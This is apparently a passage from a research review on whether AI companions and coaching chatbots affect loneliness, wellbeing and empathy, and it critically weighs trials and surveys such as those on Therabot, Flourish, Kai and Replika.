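Finally, people used AI for different purposes. The French participants talked about their personal lives, while only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The French and deactivation trials therefore did not test opposite changes to the same kind of use, and if AI increases loneliness in both cases, it may do so for different reasons.

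### Does AI take the place of other people?

According to the substitution account, the harm occurs because people turn to AI when they would otherwise have turned to each other. This makes people lonelier only if AI reduces their contact with others and that contact protects them from loneliness better than the AI does.

Li's trial supports the claim that human contact protects people from loneliness better than a chatbot does. Students who texted a person became less lonely, while those who texted Sam, a kinder and more attentive chatbot, did not. Students would lose some of that benefit if they texted Sam instead of a friend, but the trial gives no evidence that they do this. Those who texted Sam became no lonelier than the journal writers, and nothing in the trial stopped them from seeing their friends as usual.

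The deactivation trial is the best evidence that AI reduces human contact, since people saw others more when they had to do without it. It also suggests how AI can have this effect even on people who never wanted a companion. Suppose Ruth wants to know how to bleed a radiator. Martin, downstairs, could tell her in five minutes, and they might then talk for another twenty. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she gets the answer in one minute but misses a conversation that might have led to a friendship. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants described turning to people instead of AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

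However, only 7.7% of the two-week group's answers about their social lives mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI. About 19% described seeking more contact in general, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices. Giving up any absorbing technology could free up time or reduce distractions. The trial had no group that gave up something else, such as television or word games, so it can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

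Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changes in people's social lives accounted for the fall in loneliness. Spending more time socializing after one week was associated with a 0.025 SD fall in loneliness by the end, and being more satisfied with social contact was associated with a 0.054 SD fall. These analyses were exploratory, and neither change was randomly assigned. Satisfaction with one's social life is so close to not feeling lonely that the larger figure is weak evidence about cause. Time spent socializing is a better test of substitution, and it accounts for about a quarter of the total effect.

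The French results match the account's predictions, because people who talked to AI became lonelier and also saw less of others. But a brief conversation takes too little time to displace a dinner, so if it leads someone to eat alone, it must make them less inclined to go out. Perhaps it satisfies their wish to talk, or perhaps it lowers their mood. Fréget told Osmonbekov that in some cases AI may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner. In that case the low mood would cause the isolation, and the AI would not have replaced anyone. The researchers surveyed people only at the start and the end, so they can't tell which came first.

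Guingrich and Graziano found that people who used a chatbot wanted more human company for the first two weeks of their trial. They also describe a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to chatbots about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. During the trial, these people came to like spending time with others more. Both findings are about what people wanted, and wanting company does not guarantee that people see more of it. But they make it less likely that a few minutes with a chatbot leaves most people too content to seek out their friends.

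Fang and colleagues' trial adds little evidence about whether chatbots displace human contact. Heavy users of ChatGPT socialised less, which is consistent with displacement, but this could also be because people who are alone more often have more time to talk to a chatbot. Every participant used ChatGPT, so comparing the nine groups would not reveal a loss of human contact that occurred in all of them.

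Substitution therefore fits the two trials that found harm, and the other three don't contradict it. It explains the differences in wellbeing less well. The French participants became less satisfied with their lives and lower in mood, whereas the Americans who gave up AI became less lonely without any detectable improvement in mood. Rumination could explain this difference, since the French participants spent a month discussing personal matters and most of the Americans had been using AI for practical tasks. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in loneliness between people assigned to personal conversations and those assigned to impersonal ones, which seems to count against rumination. But a prompt about gratitude directs attention away from grievances, whereas the French participants chose their own topics and could return to the same quarrel every day.

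## Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people turn to chatbots?

Both probably happen, but the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger. Two randomised trials suggest that AI can also make people lonelier, but they lasted four weeks or less, and neither recruited people who had chosen an AI companion for themselves. The evidence on longer use, and on people who chose a companion, comes from surveys and online posts, which make it much harder to tell cause from effect.

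### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed every survey. Each time, participants reported how isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. According to Hedrih, between 26% and 30% had used them this way at any given time.

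People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated by the next. The usual way to separate these two directions is a cross-lagged model, which consists of a pair of equations:

Isolation in May = a + b × isolation in January + c × chatbot use in January

Chatbot use in May = d + e × chatbot use in January + f × isolation in January

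The coefficient c compares people who were equally isolated in January but used chatbots to different degrees. Suppose two people both rate their isolation at 4 in January, and one uses a chatbot on ten more days a month than the other. If c is 0.02, the heavier user should be 0.2 points more isolated in May. Likewise, f compares people who used chatbots equally but differed in how isolated they felt. Folk and Dunn found that both c and f were above zero.

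However, c can be above zero even if chatbots have no effect. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, which gives noisy answers. Suppose two women both answer 4 in January, but the second is usually closer to 5 and was having a good week. Because the second woman is generally lonelier, she is more likely to be using a chatbot, and in May she will probably answer 5. The model would count this rise as an effect of the chatbot, although she has only returned to her usual level. Comparing her with her own average over the year would remove this error, unless she had been growing steadily lonelier for another reason, such as the onset of depression.

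Sudden events are a less likely explanation. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves, new relationships and new children, and people did not use chatbots more after these events.

When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more no longer significantly predicted a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that people's sense of connection is part of a stable self-image that a chatbot is unlikely to change. That may be right, but a false effect would also be more likely to appear on the narrower, noisier measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

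### Companion users on Character.AI

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who already talked to invented characters on the companion app Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chat logs. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. The researchers measured wellbeing as the average of six answers, about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. They also asked participants how many close friends and relatives they had, and how willing they were to tell chatbots personal things.

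The share of these people who use chatbots for companionship depends on the measure. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 12% chose companionship, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 93% of those who donated logs had at least one companionship-oriented conversation.

By all three measures, companionship went with lower wellbeing. People who gave it as their main reason scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point scale than others who used Character.AI equally intensively. (The paper labels its coefficients as standardised, but its equations make sense only if wellbeing is in points.) More intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing. However, the intensity scale covers not only time spent but also whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, according to the supplement to the journal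 version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). A high score therefore partly reflects enthusiasm, and happier people may be more enthusiastic.

The gap in wellbeing between people who mainly wanted companionship and other users was larger among those who disclosed more. Among people one standard deviation above average in self-disclosure, those who mainly wanted companionship scored about 0.66 points lower, while among people one standard deviation below average there was almost no gap. Confiding in a chatbot may harm people, but people who are already struggling also have more to confide. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The pattern disappeared when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from how users described their chatbots instead of from their stated main reason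 for using them.

A single survey can't show whether low wellbeing came first, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) contacted their participants again about a year later. Of the 1,182 people, 439 responded, and most of the others had left the recruitment platform. People who had used Character.AI most intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later, and telling it more about themselves. This suggests that people can drift into companionship without looking for it.

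The evidence that this drift harms them is weaker. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and use at that point. Heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing at that time and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that companions displace human contact. But they measured time with others only in the second survey, so an event during the year, such as a close friend moving away, could have caused the heavy use, the lower wellbeing and the lack of company.

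The proposed effect is also small. An extra SD of intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and an extra SD of time with people went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying these gives a loss of about 0.02 SD in wellbeing.

### What Replika users write on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked at what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about Replika. To find active users, they searched for phrases such as "my Replika". They compared these users with people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI.

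Replika users probably differed from these groups from the start, so the researchers matched them with people who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone is a Replika user, given how often they posted on Reddit, which words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. After matching, the study had 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

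The next step, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the groups that stays constant. Suppose the share of lonely-sounding posts rises from 3% to 3.5% among Replika users and falls from 2% to 1.9% in a comparison group. The changes are +0.5 and −0.1 percentage points, so the estimated effect is 0.6 points, regardless of the initial one-point gap. This estimate is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Replika.

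The table gives the estimated change in the share of Replika users' posts that showed each kind of distress, in percentage points.

| Sign of distress | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with no AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
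| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

The increase in loneliness is roughly one more lonely-sounding post per 200. Replika users also began to write more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues consider a good sign. Replika users wrote more about grief than the two groups that used other AI products, but not more than people who did not post about AI.

One problem is that the researchers counted from a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come long after they started using the app. Another is that difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of an event that coincides with the start of use. One man whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his girlfriend and chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who reminded him of her. A bereavement like his could lead someone to a companion app and also make their posts sadder for a year.

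Matching may also have created some of the effect through regression to the mean. On average, loneliness in Replika users' posts barely changed, while it fell in all three comparison groups. The researchers matched Replika users who were always lonely with other people whose earlier posts sounded equally lonely. Some of those people were probably only temporarily lonely, so their loneliness would tend to fall anyway.

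Language is an imperfect sign of wellbeing. The software that labelled the posts was right about 90% of the time in tests. If 10 posts in 1,000 express loneliness, software that mislabels 10% of those posts and 10% of the rest would find nine of the 10 and wrongly flag 99 others, so a change in what people write about could easily look like a change in how they feel. Someone who explains in a Replika forum why they downloaded the app will probably mention being lonely, but they may be better off than before if they have found a place where they can admit it.

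### Do companions help the connected and harm the isolated?

In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that AI companions could deepen social inequality. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with plenty of friends use companions to practise for human relationships, while isolated people use them to replace those relationships. The people who most need human support would then be the most exposed to harm.

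This could happen because isolated people use companions more, or because the same use harms them more. There is good evidence for the first explanation. Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people later increased their use, and the Stanford team found that Character.AI users with fewer close ties were more likely to want companionship.

The second difference was small. Among people with networks one SD below average, the share who mainly wanted companionship was about 6 percentage points higher than among people one SD above average. The team's analysis of social networks links companionship use to wellbeing that is 0.22 points lower. If that link is causal, the extra companionship users would add only about 0.01 points to the roughly one-point gap in wellbeing between the two groups. But everyone in the study already used Character.AI, so this calculation leaves out any tendency of isolated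 people to join such apps.

Press coverage has overstated the evidence that AI companions harm isolated people more than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. In the paper it describes, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing, and the association was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 points per standard deviation of intensity) than for people with large ones (0.14 points).

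Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, and the size of a person's social network didn't significantly change this association. A model in which network size made no difference fitted the data 6.55 times better than one in which it did. But the estimate is imprecise. For someone with a network one SD below average, the gap in wellbeing could be from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the study can't rule out that isolated people fare considerably worse.

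Other studies suggest that isolated people benefit more. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for company. Users scored 1.2 points lower on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale than non-users in similar circumstances. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few social ties and 0.7 among those with many.

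These differences are too large to be caused entirely by a chatbot. If scores vary as much in Guangzhou as they did among the older Americans in the scale's first test, 1.2 points is nearly 0.9 SD, more than twice the benefit that De Freitas and colleagues found immediately after a conversation with an AI companion. Older people who try talking to an AI may be unusually curious and sociable, and the survey's adjustments for health and digital circumstances would not fully account for that. Among people who used the AI equally often, those who depended on it more were lonelier.

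*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among very lonely people. This could also reflect who chooses to use a companion, since a lonely person who tries something new may be less depressed than one who tries nothing. But together with the Chinese trial in which severely lonely students improved after talking to Replika, these results make it hard to argue that companions generally harm isolated people.

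Isolated people may have less to lose, because they have few or no dinners with friends for a chatbot to replace. Age may matter for a similar reason. Users in the Stanford follow-up averaged about 30 years old at the start, an age when many people are still making friends, while a housebound widow of 80 may have few chances to. But the Guangzhou and Stanford studies also differed in country, product and measures, so comparing them can't show how much age matters.

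A companion chatbot could bring relief without reducing the underlying loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for by the AI, but the groups differed little in loneliness. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which she thinks are worth eating when someone is very hungry and has nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. She says nobody knows yet whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

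The inequality argument may be more convincing for benefits than for harms. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Someone with no close relationships could rehearse just as well, but would have nobody to talk to afterwards. AI could therefore widen the gap between connected and isolated people without making anyone lonelier.

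## Do AI systems built as coaches or guides work better than companions?

Guides have a better record than companions so far. In several trials, people who used a guide for weeks ended up less distressed or in a better mood than people who didn't, while most trials of companions have found no such benefit. But most of the guide trials used a waiting list as the comparison. The advantage largely disappeared when researchers compared guides with a workbook or ordinary ChatGPT, and none of these trials compared a guide with a companion.

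### What a guide does

A conversation with a companion has no set topic or end point. A guide works towards a goal, such as worrying less, through short sessions of exercises that psychologists developed for that purpose. *Alter egos alter engagement* (2025) describes one such guide, an animated counsellor that asks students nine open questions. The questions come from motivational interviewing, a method for helping people who are unsure about changing. They cover the student's obstacles, what has helped before and what the student values. The session ends once the student has planned one concrete next step.

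Few commercial guides are this clearly distinct from companions. Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, offers exercises but also sends daily reminders, awards badges and counts how many days in a row the student has used it. Its makers describe its chatbot, Sunnie, as both a coach and a companion. Other guides include an open chat for emotional support alongside their exercises. Most trials set no end point for using the guide other than the end of the study.

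### Flourish

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the Flourish app for six weeks in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at two American universities and a community college. Users record how they feel and talk it over with Sunnie, which suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things, walking in nature or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked half the students to use the app at least two days a week. The other half were put on a waiting list and had only their college's usual support.

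Cachia and colleagues separate outcomes that Flourish boosted from those it buffered, meaning that users held steady while the control group got worse.

| Boosted | Buffered | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Mindfulness | Negative mood |
| Belonging on campus | Flourishing (meaning, engagement and relationships) | Depression, anxiety and stress |
| Resilience | General good mood | Feeling energetic |
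| Loneliness (fell in both groups, but faster with the app) | | Confidence in academic work |

Preventing a drop in students' mood before exams can be as valuable as raising their mood by the same amount. However, this assumes that the control group's mood fell because of something like exams, not disappointment at being on a waiting list.

The effects were small. At the last survey, app users scored 0.33 SD higher on positive mood. In the statistical model, which uses all four surveys, the gap widened by 0.22 points every two weeks, or 0.66 points in total (about 0.2 SD). A similar rough calculation gives 0.15 SD for loneliness. The p-values for the significant main outcomes all lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant if the researchers divided the 5% threshold by eight, the number of main outcomes. That correction is strict, but so many p-values just under 0.05 are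 less convincing than a few well below it.

Students also used the app very little, given how many ways they changed. Cachia and colleagues put typical use at 5 to 20 minutes a week, and only 43% of students kept to two days a week throughout. (The paper gives average use as about five days a fortnight in one place and seven in another.) Perhaps a few minutes are enough if they lead someone to compliment a classmate. But the researchers had told students they would be using a "science-based well-being app", and comparing them with a waiting list can't separate the app's effect from that of expecting to improve or wanting to please the researchers. The comparison also can't show whether the AI contributed anything, since people could do many of the same exercises with pen and paper. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may have come from general engagement rather than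 the app's content.

Two of the authors, Cachia and Zhao, work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, who also led the experiments with the companion Jessie, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, report no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis. Neither step makes up for the weak control group.

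### Chatbots that deliver therapy

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed and trained on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that companion chatbots can be very engaging but are not trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

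The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 were on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms among users fell by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns. These figures don't subtract any change in the control group, and some of the improvement was probably regression to the mean. If depression had fallen by 20% on the waiting list, for instance, Therabot could account for only 31 of the 51 percentage points.

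In the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Therabot users improved significantly more than people on a waiting list after both four and eight weeks. They spent about six hours with the chatbot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. But staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which most people who confide in an app do not have. Two of the trial's leaders, Jacobson and Heinz, have since founded a company to bring Therabot to the public.

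A later trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues), was nearly five times as large. It assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with psychologists, or a waiting list. Kai combines free conversation with exercises from CBT, mindfulness and other methods. At the end, Kai users scored 2.15 points lower than the waiting list on a 21-point anxiety scale, or about 0.44 SD, and 1.99 points lower on a 27-point depression scale. They also gained 9.16 points more than the waiting list on WHO-5, a 100-point wellbeing scale, which is close to the 10 points that count as clinically relevant.

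Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did, but this is less impressive than it sounds because group therapy was no better for anxiety than waiting. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial with 977 students, reports that average anxiety scores fell from 7.22 to 6.31 among Kai's users and rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of the difference between the two groups' changes therefore comes from the waiting list getting worse. According to Dolan's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (2026), Shoshani attributes some of the students' distress to national stress and regional instability. A chatbot that is available during a bad night may be especially useful at such a time, and might help less in a calmer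 one.

Lonelier students used Kai about twice as much as less lonely students, and their anxiety fell more. This is some evidence against the view that isolated people do badly with chatbots, at least when the chatbot is a guide. But Kai's users also became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That is good if they no longer needed therapy, but not if Kai had only made their problems bearable. Shoshani, who led the trial, is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

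### Tougher comparisons

The stronger the comparison, the less impressive guides look.

| Study | People, length | Compared with | Result for the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and colleagues | 299, ten weeks | Nothing | Depression fell by 0.93 SD |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 995, twelve weeks | Waiting list | Anxiety 0.44 SD lower |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147, three weeks | No treatment | Depression 0.47 SD lower |
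| Kuta and colleagues | 147, three weeks | ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 540, six weeks | Workbook with the same course | No significant difference |

The largest effect comes from a study without a control group, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed American adults with at least moderate symptoms who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Depression fell by a large amount on average, but the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding.

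*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) used a much better control. The research team, which includes staff of the company Limbic, gave one group the company's app, Limbic Care, and the other a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises in the same order. They paid people for answering surveys but not for using either product. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. A trial of this size could miss a benefit smaller than about 0.2 SD, but if time with the chatbot were what helps, nearly four times as much use should have produced a clear advantage.

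Anxiety fell further among people who chose the app's guided sessions, which explore a problem and recommend an exercise. But they weren't assigned to those sessions, and people who finish structured exercises may be more motivated to get better.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of a guide and a general assistant is a small trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026). One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that asks about a problem and then helps the user find a small step towards a solution. Another group had nine conversations with ChatGPT, and a third had no treatment. Compared with no treatment, depression scores fell by 0.47 SD more with ChatMind and 0.44 SD more with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety or wellbeing. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT,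 the trial was likely to detect a difference between them only if it was about 0.55 SD or more, so one could still be moderately better.

More people completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), so structure may discourage some users. In contrast, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 45 students, found that students kept to their programme in 71% of weeks with a guide that taught mindfulness skills, compared with 42% with a general chatbot. With about 15 students in each group, chance could easily explain the difference.

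Weak controls therefore probably account for much of the apparent advantage of guides. Structure may still help. Both groups in the Limbic trial did structured exercises, so the trial suggests only that chatting adds little to them. Kuta and colleagues also gave their ChatGPT users some structure. They asked them to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, three times a week for at least ten minutes, which in effect turned an assistant into a guide. The French participants who became lonelier after a month of daily personal conversations had no such purpose. That contrast fits the idea that having a purpose matters more than which product people use, but the two trials also measured different outcomes in different kinds of people.

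The choice of outcomes probably favours guides too. Researchers usually test guides on mood and symptoms, and companions on loneliness and social life. Someone can learn to manage worry alone in three weeks, but making a friend takes longer and depends on the other person. Flourish is an exception, since its trial measured loneliness and found a small benefit. The app also prompted students to approach other people, at the start of an academic year when many were looking for friends. In their review of 58 sources, Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strongest for therapeutic chatbots providing short-term relief, and they warn against applying that evidence to companions. And if a companion fails to reduce loneliness, a guide that relieves depression might fail to reduce it too.

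### Teaching self-compassion

Guides can also try to teach compassion, though so far they have mostly taught self-compassion. In *Caring with AI*, Chen, Hartanto and Cheng (2026) gave students three short sessions with a customised version of ChatGPT. In a trial with 220 participants, these students gained more self-compassion than an active control group and became less self-critical. Their self-esteem, academic engagement, depression, anxiety and stress also improved. However, the conference abstract doesn't describe the control activity, give effect sizes or mention a follow-up. The sessions may also have taught students which answers to give on the questionnaire.

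*Caring for Vincent* (Lee, Ackermans and colleagues, 2019) tested the opposite approach, in which people care for the chatbot. For two weeks, 67 people in the Netherlands chatted with a scripted bot called Vincent. One version led people through self-compassion exercises. The other described its own troubles, such as forgetting to pay for its server, and then said it had run out of money and kept getting rejected for jobs. The researchers hoped that people who comforted Vincent would learn to treat themselves the same way. Many did comfort it, with remarks such as "Everyone makes mistakes", though practical advice was more common.

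On a scale from 1 to 5, self-compassion rose by 0.12 points among people who cared for the bot Vincent and by 0.05 among people Vincent cared for, but the two rises did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.45). Lee and colleagues conclude that caring for the bot worked better, as only the first rise was statistically significant. However, one rise can easily be significant and the other not, even when both groups have changed by the same amount.

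People who began with low self-compassion improved most. Lee and colleagues doubt that this was regression to the mean because, they say, high scorers did not decline. But the sign of their test statistic implies that high scorers did decline slightly, as regression to the mean would predict. The study is more informative about attachment. After two weeks with Vincent, a bot that followed a fixed script, one participant asked, "can I keep him?" Another was angry and worried when Vincent said it would delete part of itself and then stopped replying.

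### Practising how to comfort someone

Compassion for others is partly a skill, since someone can want to relieve a friend's distress and still say the wrong thing. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested whether AI could teach that skill. They asked 968 American adults to offer support to an AI playing a person in trouble. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes. The AI's character had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, lost a parent, or learnt that a parent had cancer.

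After each of the first two conversations, one group got about 120 words of personal feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. A second group watched two videos by a human expert, totaling a minute and a half. A third group got both, and a control group got neither.

To measure expressed empathy, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, rate six behaviours in each conversation from 1 to 5. Encouraging people to say more, validating their emotions and showing that you have understood tend to make them feel heard. Giving advice they didn't ask for, turning the conversation to yourself and dismissing their feelings tend to do the opposite. If the character has just lost her job, "That sounds frightening. How did they tell you?" scores well, while "Have you updated your CV?" and "The same thing happened to me" score badly. The total is the sum of the three good ratings minus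 the sum of the three bad ones, so it ranges from −12 to 12.

| Training | Gain in overall score, compared with no training | People who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 SD | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 SD | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 SD | 26.3% |

A gain of 0.98 SD, or 2.9 points, is very large for such brief training. But only about one in five people with the AI coach improved by more than the measurement's normal fluctuation, as the last column shows. The coach improved all six behaviours. Its advantage over the videos was clearest for the three good ones, while the videos were about as effective as the coach at stopping people from giving unwanted advice. Participants rarely copied the coach's suggested sentences, and their replies remained far more varied than those of AI models given the same task.

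The scores may be high partly because the coach taught the same six behaviours that the researchers scored, and because GPT-4o played the coach, the judge and the person in trouble. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 other people to read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the AI's scores differed by ten points, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time, but when they differed by one point, people did little better than chance. The researchers say that a gain the size of the coach's would lead an observer to prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to these choices gives about 58%. Human readers can therefore see the improvement, but it is much less striking than 0.98 SD suggests.

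### Why feeling and expressing empathy came apart

Participants rated their general empathy before the conversations, but these ratings explained less than half a percent of the differences in expressed empathy. Participants were also poor judges of how they had done. Afterwards, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person, whereas the AI judge rated 9% as having done so effectively.

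Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect". They think comforting someone depends on learnt conventions, which people can lack even when they care. Someone who feels another person's pain strongly may be the quickest to offer a solution, because she wants the pain to stop. This explanation is plausible, and it shows how coaching could improve people's replies without making them care more.

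But the gap may also come from the measures. People who call themselves empathetic may just think well of themselves. Participants also knew that their partner was an AI with an invented problem, so they may not have felt what they would feel for a friend. And the judge gave higher scores to one style of comfort. A reply like "That's rotten. I'm coming over" would score low for understanding, even though a friend might feel very well understood.

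### From practice to life

Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carries over to comforting real people or lasts beyond the session. Participants practised and took the test with an AI in one session of about 20 minutes.

Psychologists call this the problem of transfer. People often improve at the task they practise without improving at similar tasks elsewhere. The AI characters were strangers who explained their troubles clearly and wanted to be heard. Suppose Ruth takes the training and then meets Martin on the stairs. He says his hip is fine when it plainly isn't, and he wants someone to carry his shopping rather than ask about his feelings. Ruth has to notice that he is in pain, decide to stop although she is late, and work out what would help. The training started after these steps, with a character who had already asked for support and a participant who was paid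 to give it.

The closest evidence that AI coaching carries over to real conversations is Dunn's experiment, in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it. This shows that practice can change what people do, but it doesn't show whether the other person was glad they talked. A direct test would randomly assign participants to coaching and, some weeks later, ask their partners or friends how well the participants listen, without revealing who had been coached.

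Skilful replies may work less well between people who know each other than between strangers. A phrase such as "it sounds like" may comfort a stranger but start to annoy a husband who hears it every evening. Rubin, Perry and colleagues found that people think less of a supportive message if they suspect the writer had help from AI. A friend who learns that Ruth practised her sympathy on a chatbot might react similarly, or might be touched that she made the effort.

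## Can a conversation with an AI make people more sympathetic or generous?

A conversation with an AI can make people more sympathetic or generous on a particular subject. After one short conversation with a suitably instructed chatbot, people tend to report more support for refugees, feel warmer towards political opponents, or give more to a charity that the chatbot recommends. But the warmth towards opponents had mostly faded a week later, and the evidence for changes in behaviour is less consistent than the evidence for changes in what people say. Nobody has yet shown that such a conversation makes people more compassionate in general.

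Kumar and colleagues tested an AI coach that taught people how to express sympathy. The experiments in this section mostly test whether a chatbot can change whom people feel sympathy for.

### Imagining being a refugee

One method is perspective-taking, or imagining a situation from another person's position. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other approaches in an experiment with 554 people in the UK. In the perspective-taking role-play, the chatbot led participants through scenes such as leaving home and arriving at a border crossing, and asked what they were thinking and feeling. In an "empathy" conversation, it asked participants to consider the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees face. With other participants, it either interviewed them about their own values without arguing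 or corrected misconceptions with facts. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 250 people in Kenya, which hosts one of the world's largest refugee populations.

The table gives the change on scales from 0 to 100, beyond any change in the control group.

| Conversation | Support for refugees, UK | Support for pro-refugee policies, UK | Support for refugees, Kenya |
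|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | +9.7 | +5.7 | +12.6 |
| Empathy | +3.6 | +2.5 | +5.6 |
| Interview | +2.9 | +1.0 (not significant) | +5.5 |
| Correcting misconceptions | +1.1 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) | +6.9 |

The role-play raised support by 0.45 SD in the UK and 0.64 SD in Kenya. The support questions cover compassion, a sense of obligation and willingness to help, so they come closer to measuring compassion than most attitude scales do. The role-play did not significantly increase how warm or trustworthy participants considered refugees in either country, but people can want to relieve a stranger's suffering without thinking better of that person.

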